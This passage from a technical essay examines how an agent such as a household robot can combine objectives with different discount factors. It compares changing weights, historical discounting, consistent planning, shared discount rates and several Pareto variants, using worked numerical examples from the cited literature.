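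For every other action in every state, the algorithm then calculates what each principal would gain or lose if the agent took that action once before returning to the policy. For another year without investing, these numbers are the −2/3 and 5/3 from before. At each later step, the algorithm multiplies each number by that principal's discount factor and adds up the results one principal at a time, starting with the most patient. Once all the running totals for an action are zero or negative, they remain so, because the less patient principals' gains shrink faster than the more patient principals' losses. When this is true of every action, no later departure from the policy can raise the total. The algorithm then works backwards from that point to find the best earlier choices.

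The resulting policy is deterministic and eventually stops depending on the counter. *Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Criteria*, which Bahmani and colleagues don't cite, had already proved that an optimal policy of this form exists when there are finitely many states and actions. It also gave an algorithm and showed that sometimes no memoryless policy is optimal, even a randomised one. The 2026 paper's main contribution is its analysis of how much computation the problem requires.

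How long a departure from the long-run policy stays worthwhile depends on how close together the discount factors are. Suppose there are two principals, and the less patient one gains K times as much from a departure as the other loses. The departure stops being worthwhile after about ln K / ln(g_1/g_2) steps, where g_1 is the larger factor. For the hotel, K is 2.5 and the ratio of the factors is 2, which gives 1.3, or two years after rounding up. If the factors were 0.90 and 0.89, the same K would give about 82 years.

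Bahmani and colleagues therefore assume that the factors are "reasonably spaced", meaning that 1/(g_1/g_2 − 1) is at most a polynomial in the size of the problem's description, and likewise for each neighbouring pair if there are more principals. Under this assumption the running time is polynomial too. To show why they need it, they give an example with factors n/(2n−1) and (n+1)/(2n+1). The algorithm has to look 762 steps ahead when n is 10, 120,324 steps when n is 100, and about 16.6 million when n is 1,000. (The paper prints ten times this last number.)

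These long calculations are necessary only for finding the exact optimum. When n is 10, both discount factors are close to 0.525, so a reward 762 steps away keeps less than 10^−200 of its value. A designer who tolerates a tiny error could stop after fifty steps.

In tests on randomly generated problems on an ordinary desktop computer, the running time grew roughly in proportion to the number of states, up to 2,000. With two principals and 30 states, it fell from about 0.3 seconds when one factor was 1.32 times the other to about 0.01 seconds when it was 16 times the other. Bahmani and colleagues also plot times for up to 100,000 states and six principals, but these leave out the first stage, solving each principal's own problem, which took most of the time on large problems. The algorithm needs all the transition probabilities and rewards in advance, so the tests don't show how well an agent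 could learn such a policy by trial and error.

In two of the paper's four worked examples, the long-run policy is the best from the first step. In the other two, departing from it at the start raises the total, by about 9% in the hotel example and about 4% in the other.

### The most patient objective takes over

The algorithm can start from the most patient principal's own optimum because everyone else's relative weight shrinks towards zero. In the household, Bob's weight is 0.3% of Alice's after ten evenings and 0.0008% after twenty. By then, a dinner would have to matter to him about 76,000 times as much as an ordinary one for the robot to cook it instead of doing the repairs.

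A larger starting weight for Bob only postpones this. With equal starting weights, he gets one dinner. If his starting weight were a thousand times Alice's, he would get thirteen, and the robot would do repairs every evening after that.

Bob keeps some influence where Alice is indifferent. If nothing in the house needs repairing one evening, the robot cooks, however small Bob's weight has become. In the long run, the weighted sum therefore acts like a strict priority for the most patient objective, with the others as tie-breakers. A designer who gives safety a discount factor of 0.99 and speed a factor of 0.95 has in effect ranked safety first in the long run, even if she meant only that safety's consequences last longer.

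Alcalá finds the same tendency when each member has separate consumption. If everyone's utility is the logarithm of their own consumption and the weights add up to 1, each member's share of total spending equals their weight. With the household's discount factors, Bob's share would fall from 50% to 36% after one period, 24% after two and 0.3% after ten. The most patient person ends up consuming nearly everything, an outcome economists call Ramsey's conjecture.

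Bob has no reason to object to the declining weights on the first evening, since they match how little he cares about distant dinners. On the twentieth evening, he may well object to still being bound by the first evening's preferences.

### Survival as evidence

Suppose neither Alice nor Bob is impatient, but they disagree about how long the robot will last. Bob thinks it has a 0.5 chance of surviving each night, and Alice thinks the chance is 0.9. Every plan then has the same value to each of them as before.

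Critch's rule for people with different beliefs gives each person a weight of w_i P_i(h), which is their starting weight times the probability they gave to everything the robot has observed. If the robot has survived t nights, Bob gave that a probability of 0.5^t and Alice 0.9^t. With constant discount factors, the weight of objective i is therefore

w_i P_i(survival for t nights) = w_i g_i^t

Pitis's update produces this weight when g is 1. Cooking first and doing repairs later then amounts to a bet on how long the robot will last. Bob gets the first evening, and Alice gets all the later ones, which Bob thinks are unlikely to come.

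In Critch's cake example, the weights could shift towards either person, depending on the colours, but here they shift only towards Alice. A breakdown would be evidence for Bob's beliefs, since he gave it a probability of 0.5 and Alice gave it 0.1, but the robot would make no decisions after it.

A single discount factor can represent a random lifetime. Shwartz (2001), in *Death and discounting*, shows that a sum with several discount factors in general represents a process with partial information rather than one with several time scales.

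We can imagine a hidden coin toss before the household's first evening. If it comes up heads, only dinners count and the robot survives each night with probability 0.5. If tails, only repairs count and the probability is 0.9. The robot never sees the coin, but each night it survives makes heads less likely. By Bayes' rule, the probability of heads falls from 0.50 to 0.36 and then to 0.24, and the robot's chance of surviving the next night rises from 0.70 to 0.76 and then to 0.81. The probabilities of heads are Bob's weights, and the chances of survival are the household's discount factors in the last column of the earlier table.

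The arithmetic is the same, but the justification for reducing Bob's weight is different. If his 0.5 was a forecast, ten nights of survival are strong evidence against it, because they were about 357 times as probable under Alice's estimate as under his. If the 0.5 expresses impatience, the ten nights are no evidence against it, and the robot still stops cooking for him after one evening.

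## Giving up another premise instead

With changing weights, the robot keeps following, for as long as it runs, the ranking that Alice and Bob held on the first evening. Pitis calls this a first-period dictatorship and says that it is, in a sense, the definition of dynamic consistency. Hayashi and Lombardi (2021), in *Social discount rate*, give an extreme case with one patient person and one who cares only about the present day. On day 1, the second person doesn't mind what he gets later, so any plan that respects both people's preferences gives him nothing from day 2 onwards. When day 2 comes, he wants something again, and Hayashi and Lombardi doubt that a planner could stick to the plan.

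One response is to treat each evening's household as a separate party and add up the utilities of all the parties. Under strong Pareto, every household has a positive weight, but there are infinitely many evenings, so the weights have to shrink for the sum to be finite. If they are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the first ten households have 99.9% of the total weight. A finite number of early households then decide almost everything, which Pitis considers not much better than letting the first household decide.

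The designer could instead ignore dates and maximise the long-run average of the daily totals. In the example of work and play, the best memoryless policy by this standard is to work forever, which gives an average of 3.00. A day of play at the start would raise the first day's total to 3.20 without lowering any later day's total, but it would leave the long-run average unchanged. More generally, *Dynamic choices, temporal invariance and variational discounting* (Dong-Xuan and Bich, 2024) cites several proofs that no ranking can both treat all periods alike and respond to every improvement in a single period.

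### Resetting the weights or letting them fade

Pitis relaxes dynamic consistency just enough to let later planners influence what the agent does. He starts from the fact that the first planner cares very little about the distant future. If the agent plays once and then works for thirty days, then whatever happens afterwards, the first planner already has a utility of about 3.09, which is more than it would get from working forever.

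Under N-step commitment, the agent updates the weights as before but resets them to their starting values every N steps. With the original numbers, it plays on one day in every N. If N is 10, this schedule is worth 3.04 to the first planner and to the planner at each reset. The agent is still inconsistent, but only at the resets. For example, on day 9 it prefers to work on day 10, but it plays on day 10 because the weights have been reset.

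Historical discounting has no sudden resets. It mixes the updated number for each objective with a fresh weight:

new y_i = m × [old y_i × g_i(s,a) / g(s,a)] + (1 − m) × w_i

Here w_i is the weight that the present planner would give objective i if there were no past to consider. The number m, from 0 to 1, determines how long the past keeps its influence. The agent follows the first planner forever if m is 1 and starts afresh at every step if m is 0.

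If the household's factor g is 0.9 and m is 0.95, Bob's weight settles at about 0.11 instead of shrinking to zero, so the robot will always cook a dinner that matters to him six times as much as usual. But it still cooks only one ordinary dinner, on the first evening, so Bob gains less from this rule than from a reset every ten evenings.

The choice of g also matters under this rule, unlike under the original update, because g scales the old weights but not the fresh ones. If m is 0.65 and g is 0.9, the robot cooks for three evenings and then does repairs forever. If m is the same but g is 1, it cooks forever. A designer who uses historical discounting therefore has to answer the question about g that Pitis left open.

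Fading influence is more useful when preferences themselves change. In Pitis's numerical example, the agent gradually stops wanting constant play and comes to value occasional play. Occasional play has a discount factor of 0.9 and a reward of 0.5 only if there was no play in the previous nine steps. The weight moves from constant to occasional play over the first ten steps. The last column shows how much the first planner values the resulting behaviour.

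| m | What the agent does | Value to the first planner |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 0.30 | Plays for 5 steps, then every 10 steps | 2.635 |
| 0.50 | Plays for 3 steps, then every 10 steps | 2.932 |
| 0.90 | Plays once, works for 14 steps, then plays every 10 steps | 3.105 |
| 0.95 | Plays once, works for 23 steps, then plays every 10 steps | 3.163 |
| 0.98 | Plays once, works for 50 steps, then plays every 10 steps | 3.198 |
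| 1 | Plays once, then works forever | 3.200 |

With m at 0.90, both planners do fairly well. The first loses only 3% of the maximum. For a later planner who values occasional play, playing now and every ten steps afterwards is worth 3.31, compared with 3.00 for working forever. However, the example favours the method, because the first planner discounts so steeply that events after step 15 hardly matter to him. If he were very patient, he would lose more by giving up control.

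### A plan that no later self will overturn

The economist Robert Strotz proposed another approach in the 1950s, which he called consistent planning. Today's planner predicts what later planners will do and chooses the best action given that prediction. This produces an equilibrium among successive selves, who still disagree about the best plan but don't want to depart from the chosen one when their turn comes.

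In *On time-consistent equilibrium stopping under aggregation of diverse discount rates*, Deng, Yu and Zhang (2023) apply this to a group that must decide when to stop a randomly changing process, such as when to exercise a financial option. They begin with any set of states in which the group would stop. In every other state, they compare the payoff from stopping now with the value of waiting until the process enters the set, and add the state to the set if stopping is better. Repeating this makes the set grow towards a limit, which is an equilibrium.

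The limit depends on the starting set, and stopping everywhere is always an equilibrium. Time is continuous in the model, so if every later self will stop at once, waiting gains nothing. The group therefore needs a way to choose among equilibria. Deng and colleagues look for one at least as good as every other in every state. They find conditions under which it exists and is the equilibrium with the most waiting, but also cases where it doesn't exist. Some of these cases arise because they allow the group to apply a non-linear function to each member's expected payoff before averaging, which gives up independence as well.

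An equilibrium can also be a poor outcome. The two hotel owners with discount factors of 2/3 and 1/3 get a total of 13.00 from investing immediately, 14.11 from waiting two years and 13.50 from never investing. Waiting is worth at least 13.50 whatever the owners do in later years, so if each year's owners give their two utilities equal weight, they will never invest. This is the only equilibrium, and it is the same outcome they reach by procrastinating, even though they are no longer mistaken about what they will do later.

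Suppose the expanded hotel earned each owner $6.5 million a year instead of $6 million.

| Years of waiting | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 14.25 | 14.75 | 14.58 | 14.31 | 14.06 |

If the owners expect to invest next year, and expect that missing that date would mean waiting four more years, next year's owners will invest, because the 14.25 from investing is more than the 14.06 from waiting. The first owners then get the plan they like best. But in similar equilibria, the first date for investing is this year, or two or three years from now, so the outcome depends on which date everybody expects.

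In the example of work and play, the only equilibrium without memory is to play every day, because each day's choice affects only that day's reward. An agent with memory could adopt a rule of playing forever after a single lapse. After the first day, lapsing would be worth 1.00 and working 3.00, so the agent would work. But after a lapse, the agent would do better to forgive itself and start again, and if it expects to do so, the threat of endless play would not deter it from lapsing.

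### One discount factor for everybody

A designer can also keep dynamic consistency and give everyone the same discount factor. Pitis wonders whether there is an "objective" time preference. If there were, the impossibility would disappear, but the designer would be replacing people's expressed preferences with ideal ones.

It isn't clear who should choose the number. The economist Martin Weitzman surveyed other economists in 2001 about the right discount rate for long-term projects. Deng and colleagues report that the mean answer was 3.96% a year, with a standard deviation of 2.94 percentage points. At the mean rate, a benefit of $1 million a century from now is worth about $21,000 today. It is worth about $360,000 at a rate one standard deviation lower, and about $1,300 at a rate one standard deviation higher.

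A group could vote on a discount rate. According to Hayashi and Lombardi, the economists Antony Millner and Geoffrey Heal suggest adopting the median voter's rate, which is time-consistent and arguably democratic but inefficient. A vote can't settle a disagreement between two people, though. In *Non-paternalistic social discounting*, Millner argues that experts who don't want to impose their opinions on others must agree on the long-run rate. Chambers and colleagues explain that, in this argument, each person allows for a small chance that she will later be convinced of a different rate. That is plausible for experts who debate ethics, but Bob, who wants his dinner tonight, may not expect anyone to change his mind.

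Another candidate for the group's discount factor is the weighted average of its members' factors. Alcalá shows that a group whose weights are fixed at every date can act like a fictional representative person with that average factor. For Alice and Bob the average is 0.7, and at that factor the household rejected a change in spending that both of them wanted.

Adopting the more patient person's discount factor has the same defect. Suppose the robot can work tonight and on the evenings five and six days from now. The household gives equal weight to Bob's reward of 0.5 for a dinner and Alice's reward of 0.3 for repairs, and discounts both with a factor of 0.9.

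| Plan | Bob | Alice | Household |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dinner tonight, repairs on both later evenings | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.84 |
| Repairs tonight, dinners on both later evenings | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.86 |

Bob and Alice both prefer the first plan, but the robot chooses the second. The designer might answer that Bob should discount at 0.9 too. The later dinners would then be worth 0.56 to him, and he and Alice would no longer both prefer the first plan. But the designer would need a reason to think that Bob's impatience is a mistake.

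### Counting the preferences of later selves

A better argument for the second plan is that Bob, who prefers the first plan tonight, will wish five days from now that the robot had chosen the second. Feng and Ke (2018), in *Social Discounting and Intergenerational Pareto*, build this idea into the Pareto condition. Their planner has to follow a unanimous preference only if everyone in every later generation shares it. They have in mind policies such as environmental projects, where people alive today might all agree to something that harms their descendants. In the household, each evening's Bob and each evening's Alice can count as separate people who care about the present and the future but not the past.

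Tonight's preferences alone leave the household without a constant discount factor, but later selves provide more weights to adjust. Suppose the household wants a factor of 0.95. Tonight's Bob values tomorrow's dinner at 0.5 times its reward, so the household gives tomorrow's Bob a weight of 0.45 to make up the difference. Tomorrow's Alice gets 0.05. In general, the self who lives s evenings from now gets a weight of

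0.95^(s−1) × (0.95 − g_i)

This is positive for everyone only if the household is more patient than both Alice and Bob. Feng and Ke prove that when people's utility functions are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others, the social discount factor must exceed the highest individual factor. If everyone has the same utility function and the number of periods is finite, it only has to exceed the lowest. So even a slight difference in tastes is enough to raise the threshold from the least patient person's discount factor to the most patient person's. They take this as support for the near-zero discount rate in the Stern review of climate policy.

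The designer can now add the rewards and use a factor of 0.95. But giving Bob's and Alice's rewards equal weight gives their selves unequal weight. The weights on all the selves, including tonight's, add up to 10 for Bob and 2 for Alice. The less tonight's Bob cares about his later selves, the more weight the household gives them to compensate. With these weights the robot cooks every evening. This weighting might be fair to people in different generations, but Alice could reasonably object that her husband's impatience has given him five times her influence.

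### Agreement under every discount factor

Hayashi and Lombardi weaken the Pareto condition differently. Their consensus Pareto condition requires the group to follow a unanimous preference only if it would stay unanimous whichever member's discount factor everyone had. Bob and Alice both prefer the dinner tonight, but Bob would prefer the two later dinners if he had Alice's discount factor, so the condition doesn't require the group to follow their shared preference.

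Their reason is that people aren't fully responsible for their patience, which depends partly on upbringing and economic circumstances. An agreement that exists only because a poor person has learned to be impatient shouldn't bind the group. They admit that this is partly an ideological judgement. The test resembles the one used to reject the duel, where a unanimous preference counted only if a single belief could justify it for everyone. Here, though, the agreement has to hold under every member's discount factor.

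Consensus Pareto implies that the group's utility is a weighted sum of its members' utilities and that its discount factor is that of one member. If the group also treats its members interchangeably and responds continuously to changes in their preferences, all the weights are equal and the discount factor is chosen by a generalised median, a family of rules that includes the median, the highest and the lowest. With two people, the group must either always use the more patient person's discount factor or always use the less patient person's. No single person determines both the group's utilities and its discounting, but the group still cannot compromise on patience.

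### Caution about the discount factor

In *On Multiple Discount Rates*, Chambers and Echenique (2018) derive three rules from axioms about fairness and comparisons between generations. The utilitarian rule averages the discounted values, and the maxmin rule takes the lowest. The multi-utilitarian rule, as Dong-Xuan and Bich describe it, averages them under several sets of weights and takes the lowest average. In an earlier version of the paper, Chambers and Echenique also discuss choosing one stream of utility over another only if it has a higher value for every discount factor in a set, which leaves many pairs unranked.

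These rules apply when everybody gets the same stream of benefits and people disagree only about how to discount it. The maxmin rule multiplies each discounted sum by one minus the discount factor, so that a constant stream has the same value under every factor, and then takes the lowest value. With factors of 0.5 and 0.9, a benefit of 1 today is worth 0.50 and 0.10, and a benefit of 1.5 tomorrow is worth 0.375 and 0.135. The lowest values are 0.10 for today and 0.135 for tomorrow, so the group waits. If both benefits are delayed by ten days, the lowest values come from the factor of 0.5, and the group prefers the smaller, earlier benefit. Once the ten days have passed, it will prefer to wait. Maxmin therefore gives up dynamic consistency, and if the group applies it to expected values, it also gives up independence, as the minimum of expected scores does.

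Dong-Xuan and Bich soften the rule by adding a penalty to the value under each factor before taking the minimum. A large penalty makes a factor less likely to determine the result, so the group can be cautious while giving implausible factors less influence than credible ones. Their rule is also time-inconsistent.

### Averaging waiting times instead of utilities

The last approach keeps the usual Pareto condition and gives up expected discounted utility for the group. *Monotone Additive Statistics* (Mu, Pomatto and colleagues, 2021) studies a single reward that arrives at an uncertain time. Suppose a delivery that Alice and Bob both want has an even chance of coming tonight or ten evenings from now. For Alice this is as good as a sure delivery in 3.74 evenings, because 0.9^3.74 is the average of 1 and 0.9^10. For Bob it is as good as a sure delivery in 1.00 evenings. The group averages these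 certain equivalents, which gives 2.37 evenings with equal weights.

In symbols, let r_i be minus the natural logarithm of person i's discount factor, c_i(T) the sure delay that is as good to them as the random delay T, and u(x) the common utility of reward x. Person i prefers x after delay T to y after delay S when

ln u(x) / r_i − c_i(T) > ln u(y) / r_i − c_i(S)

The group's preference uses the average of 1/r_i and the average of c_i. If everyone agrees, the inequality still holds after we average both sides across people, so the group's preference satisfies the Pareto condition. For Alice and Bob, the group's discount factor is about 0.83 when the delay is certain. Mu and colleagues prove that no other rule satisfies the Pareto condition if the group must also be stationary and prefer larger and earlier rewards.

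Stationarity holds because these delays add up. If a further delay is independent of the original one, each person's certain equivalent for the total delay is the sum of their certain equivalents for the two delays. The average across people adds up in the same way, so postponing two options by the same independent delay never changes their order. The rule is linear, like Harsanyi's, but it adds waiting times rather than utilities.

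It violates independence, so news about the delivery can reverse the group's preferences, although independent delays never do. Suppose a coin toss tonight decides whether the delivery will take ten evenings whatever the group chooses. If it won't, the group can have either the even gamble or a sure delivery in 2.3 evenings. Before the toss, the group prefers to plan on the gamble, which gives an average certain equivalent of 4.18 evenings, against 4.34 for the sure delivery. After a lucky toss, it prefers the sure delivery, because 2.3 evenings is less than the gamble's 2.37. If the group had to satisfy expected discounted utility as well, it would have to copy one member's preferences.

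The theorem covers a single reward that everybody values in the same way, so it doesn't determine how a robot should divide its evenings between dinners and repairs. The next table compares the approaches. Its last column assumes equal weights on the original rewards.

| Approach | Dynamic consistency | Pareto condition | Expected utility for the group | What the household robot does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
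| Changing weights | Kept | Kept | Kept | Cooks once |
| Ten-step commitment | Lost at each reset | Kept | Kept | Cooks every tenth evening |
| Historical discounting, m = 0.95 | Partly lost | Kept | Kept | Cooks once |
| Equilibrium without memory | Lost, but plans are stable | Kept | Kept | Cooks every evening |
| Common discount factor | Kept | Lost | Kept | Cooks every evening |
| Intergenerational Pareto | Kept | Only if later selves agree | Kept | Cooks every evening |
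| Consensus Pareto | Kept | Only if agreement survives every member's factor | Kept | Cooks every evening |
| Maxmin | Lost | Kept | Lost | Needs a shared benefit |
| Averaged waiting times | Kept for independent delays | Kept for single rewards | Lost | Needs a shared benefit |

With a common factor and the two weaker Pareto conditions, the designer can use a Markovian reward on the original states. But the robot then does the same job every evening unless the weights happen to produce a tie, and it needs at least a counter to share the evenings deliberately.
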